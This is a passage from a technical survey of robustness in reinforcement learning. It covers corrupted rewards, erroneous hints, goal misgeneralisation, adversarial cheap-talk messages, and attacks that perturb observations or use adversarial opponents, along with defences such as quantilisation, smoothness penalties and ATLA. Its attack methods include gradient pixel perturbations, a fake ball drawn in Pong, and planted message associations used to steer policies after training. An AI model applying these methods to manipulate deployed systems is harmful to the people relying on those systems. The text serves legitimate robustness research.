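When feedback covers only the current state, either observation could be the false one. Reports on both states leave (0, 1) as the only possible truth, because any other would mean that both places had given a false report, and the rules allow only one to do so.

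If the two reports disagreed, the agent would need a third to break the tie. In general, when up to $q$ states can give false reports, Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn a state's true reward if it receives reports about it from more than $2q$ states, or from one state known to be safe. A laboratory where a person carefully evaluates situations that the agent met elsewhere could be such a safe state. Watching a supervisor act is less reliable, because the supervisor's actions mostly reveal the value of nearby states, and the agent may misread those actions in the same place where its sensors fail. The whole remedy depends on reports failing independently of the state they describe, because a majority vote will still overrate the shower if every source does.

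The other remedy needs no extra information. Instead of going to the state with the highest observed reward, the agent picks at random from all the states that look good. Everitt and colleagues call this quantilisation. Suppose a game has 1,000 states, one of which is worth 0 but appears to be worth 1. An agent that looks for the highest reward may go straight to it. A quantilising agent might instead choose among all states that appear to be worth at least 0.968. If true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, there are about 32 of these. The agent picks the false one only once in 32 times, and its average true reward is at least

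$$0.968 \times \tfrac{31}{32} \approx 0.94$$

The general guarantee for $q$ corrupt states out of $N$, with the best choice of threshold, is $\big(1-\sqrt{q/N}\big)^2$.

| Share of states with false rewards | Guaranteed average true reward |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.94 |
| 1% | 0.81 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 25% | 0.25 |

The guarantee weakens quickly as corruption increases. Under the same assumption about rewards, an agent that ignored them and picked a state at random would earn at least 0.5 on average, which is as good as the guarantee at 10% corruption.

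The kind of randomness also matters. Many algorithms explore by occasionally taking a random action. If 99 out of 100 actions lead to the same corrupt state, a random action nearly always leads there. A quantilising agent instead chooses randomly between states, so it is as likely to choose the honest state as the corrupt one. In most games an agent can't stay in a good state, so it would need the general version of the method, which first evaluates every fixed policy. Everitt and colleagues offer that version only as theory, because it needs far too much computation to run.

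### Hints that are sometimes wrong

Designers often add extra rewards as hints to speed up learning, and some researchers now use language models to supply these hints. These models sometimes recommend the wrong move. In *Navigating Errors*, Edmondson and Petrick (2025) measured how many wrong hints common learning algorithms can tolerate.

The experimenters used two simple navigation tasks, Frozen Lake (a grid with holes in the ice) and Point Maze (in which the agent pushes a ball). The hints rewarded progress along the edges of the map, whereas agents without hints preferred a diagonal route, so an agent's route showed whether it had learned from the hints. The experimenters reversed hints with a set probability, the error rate, so that good moves were penalized and bad moves rewarded. They trained each algorithm 15 times at each error rate.

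On Frozen Lake, tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for every action in every position, coped well until about 35% of the hints were wrong. DQN, which replaces the table with a neural network, became unstable above 10%, though only one of the DQN agents trained at error rates up to 30% failed to find a good policy. On Point Maze, PPO (proximal policy optimisation) coped with 30%, while SAC (soft actor-critic) became unstable above 20%. At around 40%, all four algorithms struggled.

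Edmondson and Petrick suggest that DQN and SAC did worse because they store past experiences and train on them repeatedly, so they learn from a single wrong hint many times. In each task, the algorithm that stores experiences was the less tolerant one, but two pairs of algorithms are weak evidence. Recomputing the hint each time the algorithm reuses an experience might fix this, but they did not test it.

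The breakdown near 40% is roughly what simple averaging would predict. If a correct hint is worth $H$ and the experimenter reverses it with probability $e$, the average hint is

$$(1-e)H - eH = (1-2e)H$$

At an error rate of 30%, the average still points the right way, with 40% of its original strength. That falls to 20% at an error rate of 40%, and to zero at 50%. The number of hints an agent needs to tell which way the average points is proportional to $e(1-e)/(1-2e)^2$, so learning takes about nine times as long at 30% as at 10%, and more than four times as long at 40% as at 30%.

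The result is less reassuring than "30% misleading rewards" may sound, because the reversals are random. Each reversed hint points the wrong way, but together the errors are noise in the sense used here and tend to average out. Hints that were wrong in the same places every time, as a language model's might be if it misunderstood the map, would not. They would be closer to the corrupt rewards above, except that the policy would still receive the true reward for reaching the goal, which could correct them.

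The final policies also differed in a way that success rates would not have shown. In tests, SAC agents kept to the edges. When PPO agents always took the mean of the policy's action distribution, they followed the diagonal, a route they had not taken in training. Edmondson and Petrick do not explain this.

### Correct rewards and a cue that stops working

A policy can learn the wrong goal even when its rewards and observations are accurate. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, one of the Procgen games. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, so learning to go right earned the same reward as learning to go to the coin.

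Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places and tested the policies without further training. The agents still dodged the enemies and crossed the level, but they often ran straight past the coin. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the policy keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one the designer rewarded. An agent that got stuck or died would instead show a failure of capability.

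The coin had some influence on these policies, since they missed it less often than a policy that could not see it would have. But the network's estimate of future reward was almost the same with and without a coin on the screen. In another test, the agent could pass through the wall at the end of the level. It kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, although its estimate of future reward was highest just before the wall. So the policy and the estimate relied on different cues, neither of which was the coin.

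A training score doesn't show which cue a policy has learned. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned the colour more than the shape, though the designer might have intended either. A policy can come to rely on a tool's name in the same way if every tool in training does what its name suggests.

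When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun training levels, the policies missed it far less often, and randomizing a larger share of levels helped more. In their mazes, a piece of cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and the agent learned to go to the corner. When they instead placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agent still used location as a cue until the region was quite large.

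In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested much smaller shares of training levels in which the cue fails, from 0.001% to 10%, in three maze games of their own. In one game, the cheese is usually in the corner, and in another, it is usually on a dish. In the third, the player collects keys to open chests, and only the chests earn a reward. Training levels usually have few keys and many chests, so collecting every key is a good habit, but it wastes time when keys are plentiful.

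With domain randomization, the policies needed about 1% of such levels in the dish game and about 10% in the other two games. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule.

A short calculation explains why rare exceptions may have so little effect. Scale the returns so that they lie between 0 and 1, and let $\alpha$ be the share of levels in which the cue fails. A policy that follows the cue everywhere plays perfectly in the other levels, so its average return is at least

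$$V^* - \alpha$$

where $V^*$ is the best possible average. If the cue fails in 1% of levels, following it costs at most 0.01. Training never reaches the exact optimum, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best return, it may well stop at a policy that ignores the cheese. The argument proves that this can happen, not that it will. That depends on which rule the network learns more easily.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared domain randomization with an adversary that chooses the training levels. The adversary doesn't falsify anything. It looks for levels with high regret, which is the difference between the best possible return in a level $\theta$ and the return that the policy earns there:

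$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Regret is a better target for the adversary than a low return. Suppose the policy always runs to the corner. In a maze where a wall blocks every route to the cheese, it earns 0, but the regret is also 0 because no policy could earn more. In a maze where the cheese has moved, it also earns 0, but a better policy could earn 0.9. An adversary that selects mazes only for low returns might fill the training with impossible ones. An adversary that selects for regret keeps choosing mazes with moved cheese until the policy learns to reach the cheese. In theory, if a policy can see the whole level and its worst-case regret is within a small distance of the lowest possible, it falls short of the best possible return by no more than that distance on any mixture of levels from the game.

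The experiments mostly agreed with the theory. In the corner game, every version of the adversary produced policies that found the cheese when only 1% of levels had it outside the corner. Domain randomization failed at that share. The strongest version of the adversary worked in all three games at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000. However, it used a program that calculated the best possible return in each level, which designers of more complicated games would not have.

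Without that program, the adversary has to estimate the best possible return, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the highest return that the agent had ever earned in the level. This method failed badly in the game of keys and chests. The habit of collecting keys does the most harm in levels with few chests, but an agent rarely scores well in those levels by luck, so the estimate of the best return stayed low, and so did the estimated regret. One version of the adversary did worse than plain domain randomization.

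When the cue never failed in the training levels, the adversary could help only if it could edit a level to break the cue. All the methods also need an accurate reward in the rare levels. If the reward were wrong there too, extra practice in those levels would train the policy to behave wrongly.

### Messages that have nothing to do with the task

Information that a policy should ignore can also mislead it. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that don't directly affect anyone's payoff. *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi et al., 2023) added such messages to what a learning agent observes. The agent still saw the true state of the game, and the messages changed neither the rewards nor the effects of its actions. The sender could only choose a fixed rule that assigned a message to each state.

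Lu and colleagues prove that these messages have no effect on an agent that keeps a separate table entry for each situation and starts out treating all messages alike, because learning about one situation doesn't change the other entries. A neural network uses the same weights for every situation, so an update that improves play in one can worsen it in another. The messages can increase or reduce this interference.

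An adversary that had learned which messages to send prevented agents from learning properly in three small control tasks and a simplified version of the video game Breakout. A friendly sender with the same limited powers helped agents learn faster. Updates from early and late moments in a game tended to conflict under the hostile messages and reinforce each other under the friendly ones, which supports the explanation that the messages act on the network's shared weights.

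The messages could also prepare a policy for later manipulation by training it to associate certain messages with certain actions. After training, a sender who knew the association could use it to steer the agent, for example by making a robot arm reach for a different target. The agent's training score may not reveal the association, since the sender can leave it unused until after training.

Such an attack takes a lot of preparation. The adversary learned from the results of complete training runs, which meant training more than eight million small agents for the simplest task. That took only two hours on four graphics processors, but the computation needed would rise steeply with larger networks and longer games. A less far-sighted adversary, which adjusted its messages while the agent was learning, had little lasting effect because the agent learned to ignore it.

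The obvious defence is to remove inputs the task doesn't need. Lu and colleagues point out that these inputs are hard to identify automatically, because each message depends on the state of the game and so contains some real information about it. They suggest defending against steering after training by checking for observations unlike any the policy saw while it was learning.

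## Training against worst-case errors in observations

A policy that learned nothing wrong from honest training can still fail if someone tampers with its observations. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) changed the screens of four Atari games by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the trained policies played far worse. Research on this problem grew quickly afterwards.

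Huang and colleagues trained policies for Pong, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Chopper Command, using DQN, A3C (a close relative of A2C) and TRPO (a forerunner of PPO) on each game. Each network received the last four screens, shrunk to 84 × 84 grey pixels, as 28,224 brightness values between 0 and 1.

### Changes too small to see

The attack works out, for every pixel, whether a little more or a little less brightness would make the policy's preferred action look worse. It then moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction:

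$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the screen, $\theta$ is the network's weights, and $y$ is the action the policy prefers. The loss $J$ rises as the network favors that action less. The attack assumes this action is a good one, which is reasonable for a policy that plays well.

An attack's tiny changes can have a large effect because they all push the output in the same direction. If the network's output were a weighted sum of the 28,224 inputs, with weights of equal size, random changes of size $\epsilon$ would mostly cancel. Their typical total effect would grow with the square root of the number of inputs, and the attack's effect would grow with the number of inputs. The attack would therefore have as much effect as random changes 168 times larger, since 168 is the square root of 28,224. Real networks aren't weighted sums, but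 they often behave like one over surprisingly large regions of input space.

With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the attack cut the average return by half or more in many cases. All three algorithms produced vulnerable policies, and DQN's were the most vulnerable. Changes this small would be lost in an ordinary image file, which stores 256 levels of brightness about 0.004 apart. To make them, an attacker would need access to the numbers that enter the network.

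Huang and colleagues also tried attacks without access to the policy's weights. The attacker trained a separate policy for the same game, calculated the harmful changes for that policy, and applied them to the target. This did less damage, but in most games it still lowered returns considerably, even when the two policies were trained with different algorithms.

Another version of the attack concentrates the same total change in a few pixels. At $\epsilon = 0.001$, that is enough to turn about 28 black pixels white. For a given $\epsilon$, this version did the most damage. In Pong it drew a fake ball below the real one, and the policy missed the real ball. A person would see this change and might be fooled by it too, so it's rather different from an invisible error.

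*Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Fujimoto, Suetterlein et al., 2024) proposes measuring such damage over time by starting the attack halfway through a test. In a deterministic game with fixed random seeds, a second run without the attack is identical up to that point, so any later difference in score is due to the attack.

### When the observation and the true state differ

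*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalizes the problem as a state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). An SA-MDP is an ordinary MDP with a perturbation set $B(s)$ for each state $s$, which contains the states an adversary may show in place of $s$.

The adversary is a function $\nu$ that picks one state from the set. The policy sees $\nu(s)$ and acts on it, while the game carries on from the true state $s$. For a fixed policy $\pi$ and a fixed adversary, with $p$ for the transition probabilities, the expected return from state $s$ is

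$$V_{\pi,\nu}(s) = \sum_a \pi\big(a \mid \nu(s)\big) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V_{\pi,\nu}(s')\big]$$

The false state appears only inside the policy. Rewards and transitions depend on the true one.

In a POMDP, the observation probabilities are part of the game, and a player can plan around them. In an SA-MDP the adversary chooses them to suit the policy it faces. The return against the worst adversary is

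$$V^{\min}_{\pi}(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^{\min}_{\pi}(s')\big]$$

A worst adversary always exists for a fixed policy, because the policy becomes part of the adversary's environment and the adversary therefore faces an ordinary MDP. In this MDP, the adversary sees the true state, its action is the state it shows the agent, and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. An ordinary MDP has an optimal policy that needs neither memory nor randomness, so some worst adversary needs neither. In a small game, one can find the adversary's values by starting from any guess and applying the Bellman equation repeatedly, since each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$.

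The theory assumes that the adversary's choice depends only on the current state. The adversary in the tiger game, which could reverse two growls per round, would meet this assumption only if the state also included the number of reversals left.

### Why there may be no best policy

Finding the best policy is harder. Zhang and colleagues show this with a game of three states, which can be pictured as rooms. The player either stays in a room or moves to the next, and room 3 leads back to room 1. The player gets 1 point for leaving room 1 or for staying in room 2 or room 3, and nothing otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.99, a player who sees the true room moves out of room 1, stays in room 2, and gets a return of 100.

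If the adversary can show any room in place of any other, the player earns nothing in any of them. In room 1 the adversary shows room 2, so the player stays. In the other two rooms it shows room 1, so the player leaves.

| Policy | Worst-case return from room 1 | From room 2 | From room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy for the honest game | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
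| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Errors in the observation don't affect the coin toss because it ignores the observation. No policy without randomness does at least as well as the coin toss from all three rooms, though in an ordinary MDP there is always one that does at least as well from every state.

No policy that looks only at the current observation is best from every room. To earn 100 from rooms 2 and 3, the player must always stay there. If it sometimes moves when it sees room 1, the adversary can show it room 1 in the other rooms and make it leave. The player must therefore stay whatever it sees, so it earns nothing from room 1, where the coin toss earns 50.

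The proof that no optimal policy exists applies only to a single policy that is best from every starting point at once. A designer who knows how often the game starts in each room can instead look for the policy with the highest average across those starts, and in a finite game such as this one, such a policy exists.

The result also applies only to policies without memory. In this game, a player who knows the starting room and remembers its own moves can work out where it is and ignore the screen. Most games involve more chance, but past observations can still help.

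### Penalising changes in the action

If the policy would take the same action for every state in $B(s)$, the adversary can't do any harm. Zhang and colleagues turn this into a bound. They measure how far two action distributions differ by their total variation distance $D_{TV}$, the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of actions. For a policy $\pi$ with clean return $V_\pi$,

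$$\max_s \big\{V_{\pi}(s) - V^{\min}_{\pi}(s)\big\} \le \alpha \, \max_s \max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\, \pi(\cdot\mid \hat{s})\big)$$

$$\alpha = 2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\max|R|$$

The left side is the largest robustness gap from any state. The bound supports training a smooth policy, but it's too loose to guarantee much. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, $\alpha$ is 19,802, while the highest possible return is 100. The bound is therefore useful only if the adversary can shift the action probabilities by no more than about half a percentage point.

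The training method adds a penalty for lack of smoothness. For a robot policy trained with PPO, the network outputs an average action $\mu(s)$, and the actual action varies around it with covariance $\Sigma$. The penalty is

$$\frac{1}{2} \sum_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \big(\mu(\hat{s})-\mu(s)\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat{s})-\mu(s)\big)$$

In one dimension, a false observation adds 0.5 if it moves the average action by one standard deviation, and 0.02 if it moves the average action by a fifth of a standard deviation.

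During training, the policy plays with honest observations. For each state it visits, the program searches $B(s)$ for the false observation that would change the action most. It then updates the network to raise the return and reduce the penalty, with a weight $\kappa$ that sets how much smoothness counts. The designer has to choose $B(s)$ and $\kappa$.

Zhang and colleagues tried two ways to do the search. One follows the gradient with random noise added, because the gradient is zero at the honest observation and the search would otherwise stay there. The other, convex relaxation, calculates an upper limit on how far the output could move anywhere in the set. Both add computation to every update but require no extra play.

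DQN picks the action with the highest estimated value, so the penalty applies when some false observation would bring another action's estimated value close to or above that of the preferred action. The table shows results on three Atari games, where the adversary could change each pixel by 1/255, one level of brightness. Each cell gives the clean score followed by the score under a multi-step gradient attack.

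| Training method | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | 21 / −21 | 34.0 / 0 | 1,308 / 56 |
| Attack on half the frames in training | 10.1 / −21 | 25.4 / 0 | 1,126 / 9 |
| Penalty, gradient search | 21 / 21 | 33.9 / 23.7 | 1,245 / 1,006 |
| Penalty, convex relaxation | 21 / 21 | 30.0 / 30.0 | 1,235 / 1,232 |

The plain DQN policy won every point in Pong on clean frames and lost every point under attack. Adding attacked frames to the training data, the most obvious form of adversarial training, lowered the clean scores and gave no protection. The penalty protected the policy very well and lowered clean scores only slightly, except in Freeway, where the convex version scored about 12% lower.

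Convex relaxation can also prove that no allowed change would alter a particular action. It proved this for every action in the test games of Pong and Freeway, and for 98% of actions in BankHeist. These proofs cover any attack that stays within 1/255, including attacks nobody has invented yet. In RoadRunner, the proof covered only 48% of actions, although the attacks Zhang and colleagues tried didn't lower the score.

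The penalty helped less evenly on simulated robots. On Humanoid, a walking figure with 376 numbers in its observation, plain PPO scored 5,271 without an attack and 884 under the strongest attack. Adding the penalty with gradient search raised those scores to 6,624 and 6,074, so it helped even without an adversary. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the penalty raised the return under attack from 733 to only 1,403, while returns without an attack were above 3,000.

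### Training against a learned adversary

A smooth network isn't always enough, because a plan that works well when observations are accurate can work badly when they are false. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two bridges across a valley, one short and narrow, the other long and wide. The short bridge is better for a traveller who can see clearly, but in fog the traveller should take the wide one. Making a policy smooth near the narrow bridge won't lead it to choose the wide one.

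The group that introduced the SA-MDP had already shown this problem without a neural network. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), an agent crosses a grid with traps, and its policy is an exact table. By shifting the observed position by one cell, the adversary could repeatedly send an agent with the best policy for honest observations into a trap.

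Their remedy is ATLA, short for alternating training with learned adversaries. It uses the fact that the worst adversary for a frozen policy is the solution to an ordinary learning problem. The adversary is a second neural network that sees the true state and outputs a change to it. The program clips the change to fit $B(s)$. Training then repeats two steps:

1. Freeze the adversary, let the agent play on the false observations, and update the policy with PPO to earn a higher return.
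2. Freeze the policy, play again, and update the adversary with PPO, giving it the agent's rewards with the sign reversed.

The second step needs its own gameplay, which roughly doubles the experience required. Each side also learns against an opponent that keeps changing, and they aren't guaranteed to settle on the best policy for the worst case.

The learned adversary was a much stronger attack than the earlier ones. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the strongest earlier attack reduced a plain PPO policy's return from 5,687 to 268, and the robot barely moved forward. The learned adversary made the robot walk backwards and reduced the return to −872. It also reduced the return of a policy trained with the smoothness penalty from 3,412 to 2,511. A policy's return under a particular attack is therefore only an upper limit on its worst-case return, since a stronger attack may lower it.

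With a fixed adversary $\nu$, the false observations have fixed probabilities, so the agent faces a POMDP. Memory should therefore matter, because the best policy in a POMDP generally depends on the history. In the grid, Zhang and colleagues used a POMDP solver to find a policy with eight memory states, which earned almost the full reward against the adversary that had defeated the original policy. This is a best case, because the solver had the adversary's exact strategy and the adversary could not adapt.

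Zhang and colleagues used an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next, for the larger tasks. They trained 21 agents for each setting and reported the one with median robustness. The table gives returns without an attack, followed by the lowest return under six kinds of attack.

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 5,687 / −872 | 7,117 / −660 |
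| PPO with memory | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,696 / −513 | 5,609 / −886 |
| Earlier adversarial training | 2,755 / 291 | 4,058 / 733 | 3,469 / −672 | 5,241 / 447 |
| Smoothness penalty | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
| ATLA | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,417 / 2,170 |
| ATLA with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
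| ATLA with memory and penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

Memory alone did little to improve robustness. A policy trained on clean observations was slightly more robust with an LSTM than without one on three robots, but less robust on HalfCheetah. During training, it had never needed its memory to correct a false reading. Adding memory to ATLA raised returns on all four robots, both with and without an attack, although the gain under attack on HalfCheetah was small compared with the variation between episodes.

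The memory result warrants some caution because the proof that a worst adversary exists, and that ordinary training can look for it, applies to policies without memory. Against a policy with memory, the worst adversary might need to keep track of what the policy has seen, so the attacked returns in those rows could be further from the true worst case.

ATLA without memory was not better than the penalty. According to the paper's text, it outperforms the penalty on Hopper and Walker2d, but the paper's table shows lower returns under attack on both. The combination was the most robust on every robot, which fits the idea that the two methods repair different faults, since the penalty makes the network less sensitive and training against the adversary prepares the policy to plan for false readings.

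The row for earlier adversarial training shows a return of 2,755 on Hopper without an attack in the 2021 experiments. In Zhang and colleagues' 2020 experiments, a similar method got only 174 under the same condition. That low return probably had something to do with the implementation. The weak protection against attacks seems to be a more general problem, because in both papers the older method did worse under attack than plain PPO on Hopper and Walker2d.

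Protection can also lower the clean return. On HalfCheetah, the smoothness penalty shrank the robustness gap from 7,777 to 604 but halved the clean return. On Hopper, the clean return fell to 1,436 with the largest weight $\kappa$ that Zhang and colleagues tried, and no choice of $\kappa$ gave a return under attack as high as that of the ATLA agents.

### Finding the adversary without extra play

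PPO learns only from the current policy's recent play, which it then discards. Off-policy algorithms such as SAC reuse stored experience, so they need much less play. ATLA doesn't combine well with them because its adversary has to learn from the behaviour of a frozen policy, and an off-policy agent changes constantly.

Nakanishi and colleagues avoid this with a method they call virtual alternative training (VALT). SAC already learns a function $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the return from taking action $a$ in true state $s$. The adversary's objective is the opposite of the agent's, so it can use the same function to estimate how much harm each false observation would do. If the adversary shows $\hat{s}$, the policy takes the action it would choose in $\hat{s}$, and $Q$ estimates what that action is worth in $s$. The adversary therefore doesn't need its own value function or any separate play.

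VALT also softens the adversary. Instead of always showing the worst observation, it draws one at random with probability

$$\nu(\hat{s} \mid s) \propto p(\hat{s} \mid s)\, \exp\big(-V(s,\hat{s})/\alpha\big)$$

where $p$ is a uniform distribution over the perturbation set, $V(s,\hat{s})$ is the estimated return if the agent sees $\hat{s}$, and $\alpha$ now sets how soft the adversary is.

Suppose three false observations would lead to returns of 8, 5 and 2. A strict adversary always shows the third. With $\alpha = 3$, the soft adversary shows them 9%, 24% and 67% of the time, for an average return of about 3.3. The average approaches the worst case of 2 as $\alpha$ shrinks, and approaches 5 as $\alpha$ grows, because the adversary's choice becomes uniformly random. The designer can therefore use $\alpha$ to choose a point between training on random noise and training against a strict adversary.

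In each round of training, the agent first plays, often with a mixture of clean and perturbed observations, and stores what happens. The program then updates $Q$, assuming that the soft adversary will choose the next observation. Finally, it holds the adversary fixed and improves the policy against it. One version, VALT-SOFT, trains a neural network to approximate the distribution above. Another, VALT-EPS, approximates a similar adversary by mixing random observations from the set with the worst one that a gradient search can find. Both take more computation per update than plain SAC.

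Nakanishi and colleagues tested the methods on the same four robots and with the same error sizes as the ATLA experiments. The table again lists clean returns, then the lowest return under any attack. The VALT and ATLA agents also used the smoothness penalty, except on Walker2d.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 10,985 / −51 | 3,199 / 2,979 | 5,866 / 337 | 6,583 / −1,953 |
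| SAC with penalty | 6,350 / 2,026 | 3,237 / 2,947 | 5,840 / 5,180 | 6,790 / 68 |
| VALT-EPS | 6,027 / 4,647 | 3,297 / 3,212 | 5,901 / 3,442 | 6,332 / 1,487 |
| VALT-SOFT | 5,881 / 3,584 | 3,228 / 2,986 | 5,604 / 4,981 | 6,719 / 2,757 |
| PPO with penalty | 5,613 / 2,839 | 3,617 / 1,528 | 4,323 / 281 | 5,543 / 3,196 |
| ATLA | 5,082 / 3,504 | 3,484 / 1,806 | 3,948 / 2,359 | 5,433 / 2,408 |

The SAC and VALT agents trained on much less experience than ATLA. They took 0.5 to 3 million steps, depending on the robot, while ATLA took 10 million steps on three of the robots and 20 million on Ant.

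The gain in robustness is less uniform. VALT-EPS was clearly the most robust method on HalfCheetah, though its clean return was 45% below that of plain SAC. On Walker2d under attack, SAC with the simple penalty did slightly better than VALT-SOFT and much better than VALT-EPS. On Ant, VALT-SOFT was the best of the SAC methods, but PPO with the penalty had a higher attacked return after about three times as many steps. Many of these returns varied widely. For example, the attacked return of VALT-EPS on Walker2d averaged 3,442, with a standard deviation of 2,428.

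Comparing SAC with PPO is difficult because one of the attacks used the agent's own $Q$ function, which estimates long-term return, to choose the worst observation. A good estimate helps train the policy, but it also helps an attacker with access to it. PPO doesn't learn a $Q$ function, so the PPO agents faced a weaker substitute for this attack.

The most surprising result may be that plain SAC, with no robust training, kept 93% of its return under attack on Hopper, a larger share than any of the PPO methods kept. Nakanishi and colleagues suggest that SAC's bonus for random behaviour makes policies more robust on some tasks. However, SAC's return collapsed under attack on the other three robots. A policy trained without attacks can therefore be robust, but its clean score doesn't show whether it is.

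### Errors that change the meaning

In all these experiments, the perturbation set allowed every number in the observation to be wrong by up to a small $\epsilon$. This was one brightness level in Atari, and between 0.05 and 0.15 for the robots in the two tables above, after rescaling their readings. The proofs and test results hold for errors of that kind. The proof that a Pong policy never changes its action doesn't cover the fake ball, because a pixel that turns from black to white changes by 255 levels.

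False clues, like the fake ball, usually require large changes to the network's input. A network that plays Fibble might receive each tile as three numbers, with a 1 for its colour and a 0 for the other two. Changing a green tile to grey turns one number from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, which are the largest changes possible. Any $\epsilon$ large enough to permit them also permits every other clue.

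A limit on the number of changed letters would be a poor guide to which changes to a text matter. "Enable" and "disable" have opposite meanings but share most of their letters, while a faithful paraphrase may share few letters with the original. In the tool-calling tests described earlier, typos and paraphrases did little harm, but misleading information about the tools did a lot.

The SA-MDP itself doesn't require small errors. $B(s)$ can be any set of states, and for Fibble it could contain exactly the ten rows that differ from the honest one in a single tile. Because this set leaves out the honest row, the adversary would have to lie every time, as in the game.

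The smoothness penalty would not suit that set, however. It would push the policy to make the same next guess for an honest row and all ten false versions of it. Those false versions are also close to other honest rows, so the penalty would push the policy to make the same guess for those too. Changing one tile at a time can turn almost any row into any other, so a policy with a penalty of zero would ignore the clues, as the coin toss does in the three rooms. Even with a smaller weight, the penalty would make the policy respond less to clues it needs.

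ATLA with memory looks more suitable. An adversary could choose which tile to falsify, and the policy could learn to compare rows, as the Fibble rule does. But the policy would have to learn that rule from wins and losses alone, and the robot results are little evidence of whether it could. The robots' false readings stay close to the truth, so the policy can mostly act as before, whereas a Fibble player has to reinterpret every clue.

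Nakanishi and colleagues' 2025 method doesn't remove this limit, since it made adversarial training more efficient for the same small errors. A larger set of allowed errors isn't automatically better. If the adversary can show anything, the current observation carries no reliable information, and the safest policy is to ignore it, as in the one-move game where the cue could always be false. The designer needs a set that includes the false observations the policy will actually encounter but leaves enough reliable information to act on. An opponent who misleads through its own moves raises the same difficulty, because the rules of the game, rather than a small $\epsilon$, limit those moves.

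## Training against adversarial opponents and forces

In a two-player game, an opponent limited to legal moves can still mislead a policy whose observations are all accurate, by choosing moves for their effect on that policy.

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested how much damage an adversarial opponent can do in four contests between simulated robots. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. In Kick and Defend, a kicker takes a football penalty against a goalkeeper. The other two are sumo matches, one between humanoids and one between four-legged "ants". Each robot observes its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints.

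Other researchers had already trained the victims by self-play, in which a policy learns by playing against copies of itself or of its training partner. The victims had played randomly chosen older versions of their opponents for 680 to 1,360 million time steps, so they had met a range of opponents, but only ones that were trying to play the game well.

### Winning without standing up

Gleave and colleagues froze a victim's weights and trained a new opponent against it with PPO. As with attacks on observations, a frozen victim leaves the adversary with an ordinary MDP to solve. If the adversary takes action $a_\alpha$ and the victim's policy $\pi_\nu$ chooses $a_\nu$, the adversary faces the transition probabilities

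$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_\nu} \pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$$

If the victim has a memory, its contents are, strictly speaking, also part of the state. The adversary earned a positive reward for a win and a negative one for a loss or a draw. It had no access to the victim's weights. It trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training. The adversary's training took about eight hours on four processor cores.

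The resulting blocker in You Shall Not Pass won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched. The goalkeeper in Kick and Defend also won while on the ground.

In humanoid sumo a player that falls loses, so the adversary could not use this trick. It learned to kneel in the centre of the ring instead. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, less often than the best normal opponents did. It did poorly in the ant version. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is easier to confuse when the opponent controls more of its input: 24 numbers for a humanoid's joints and 15 for an ant's. But the four-legged ant is also harder to topple, so the difference in results may not be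 due to input size alone.

### Unfamiliar opponents and optimised ones

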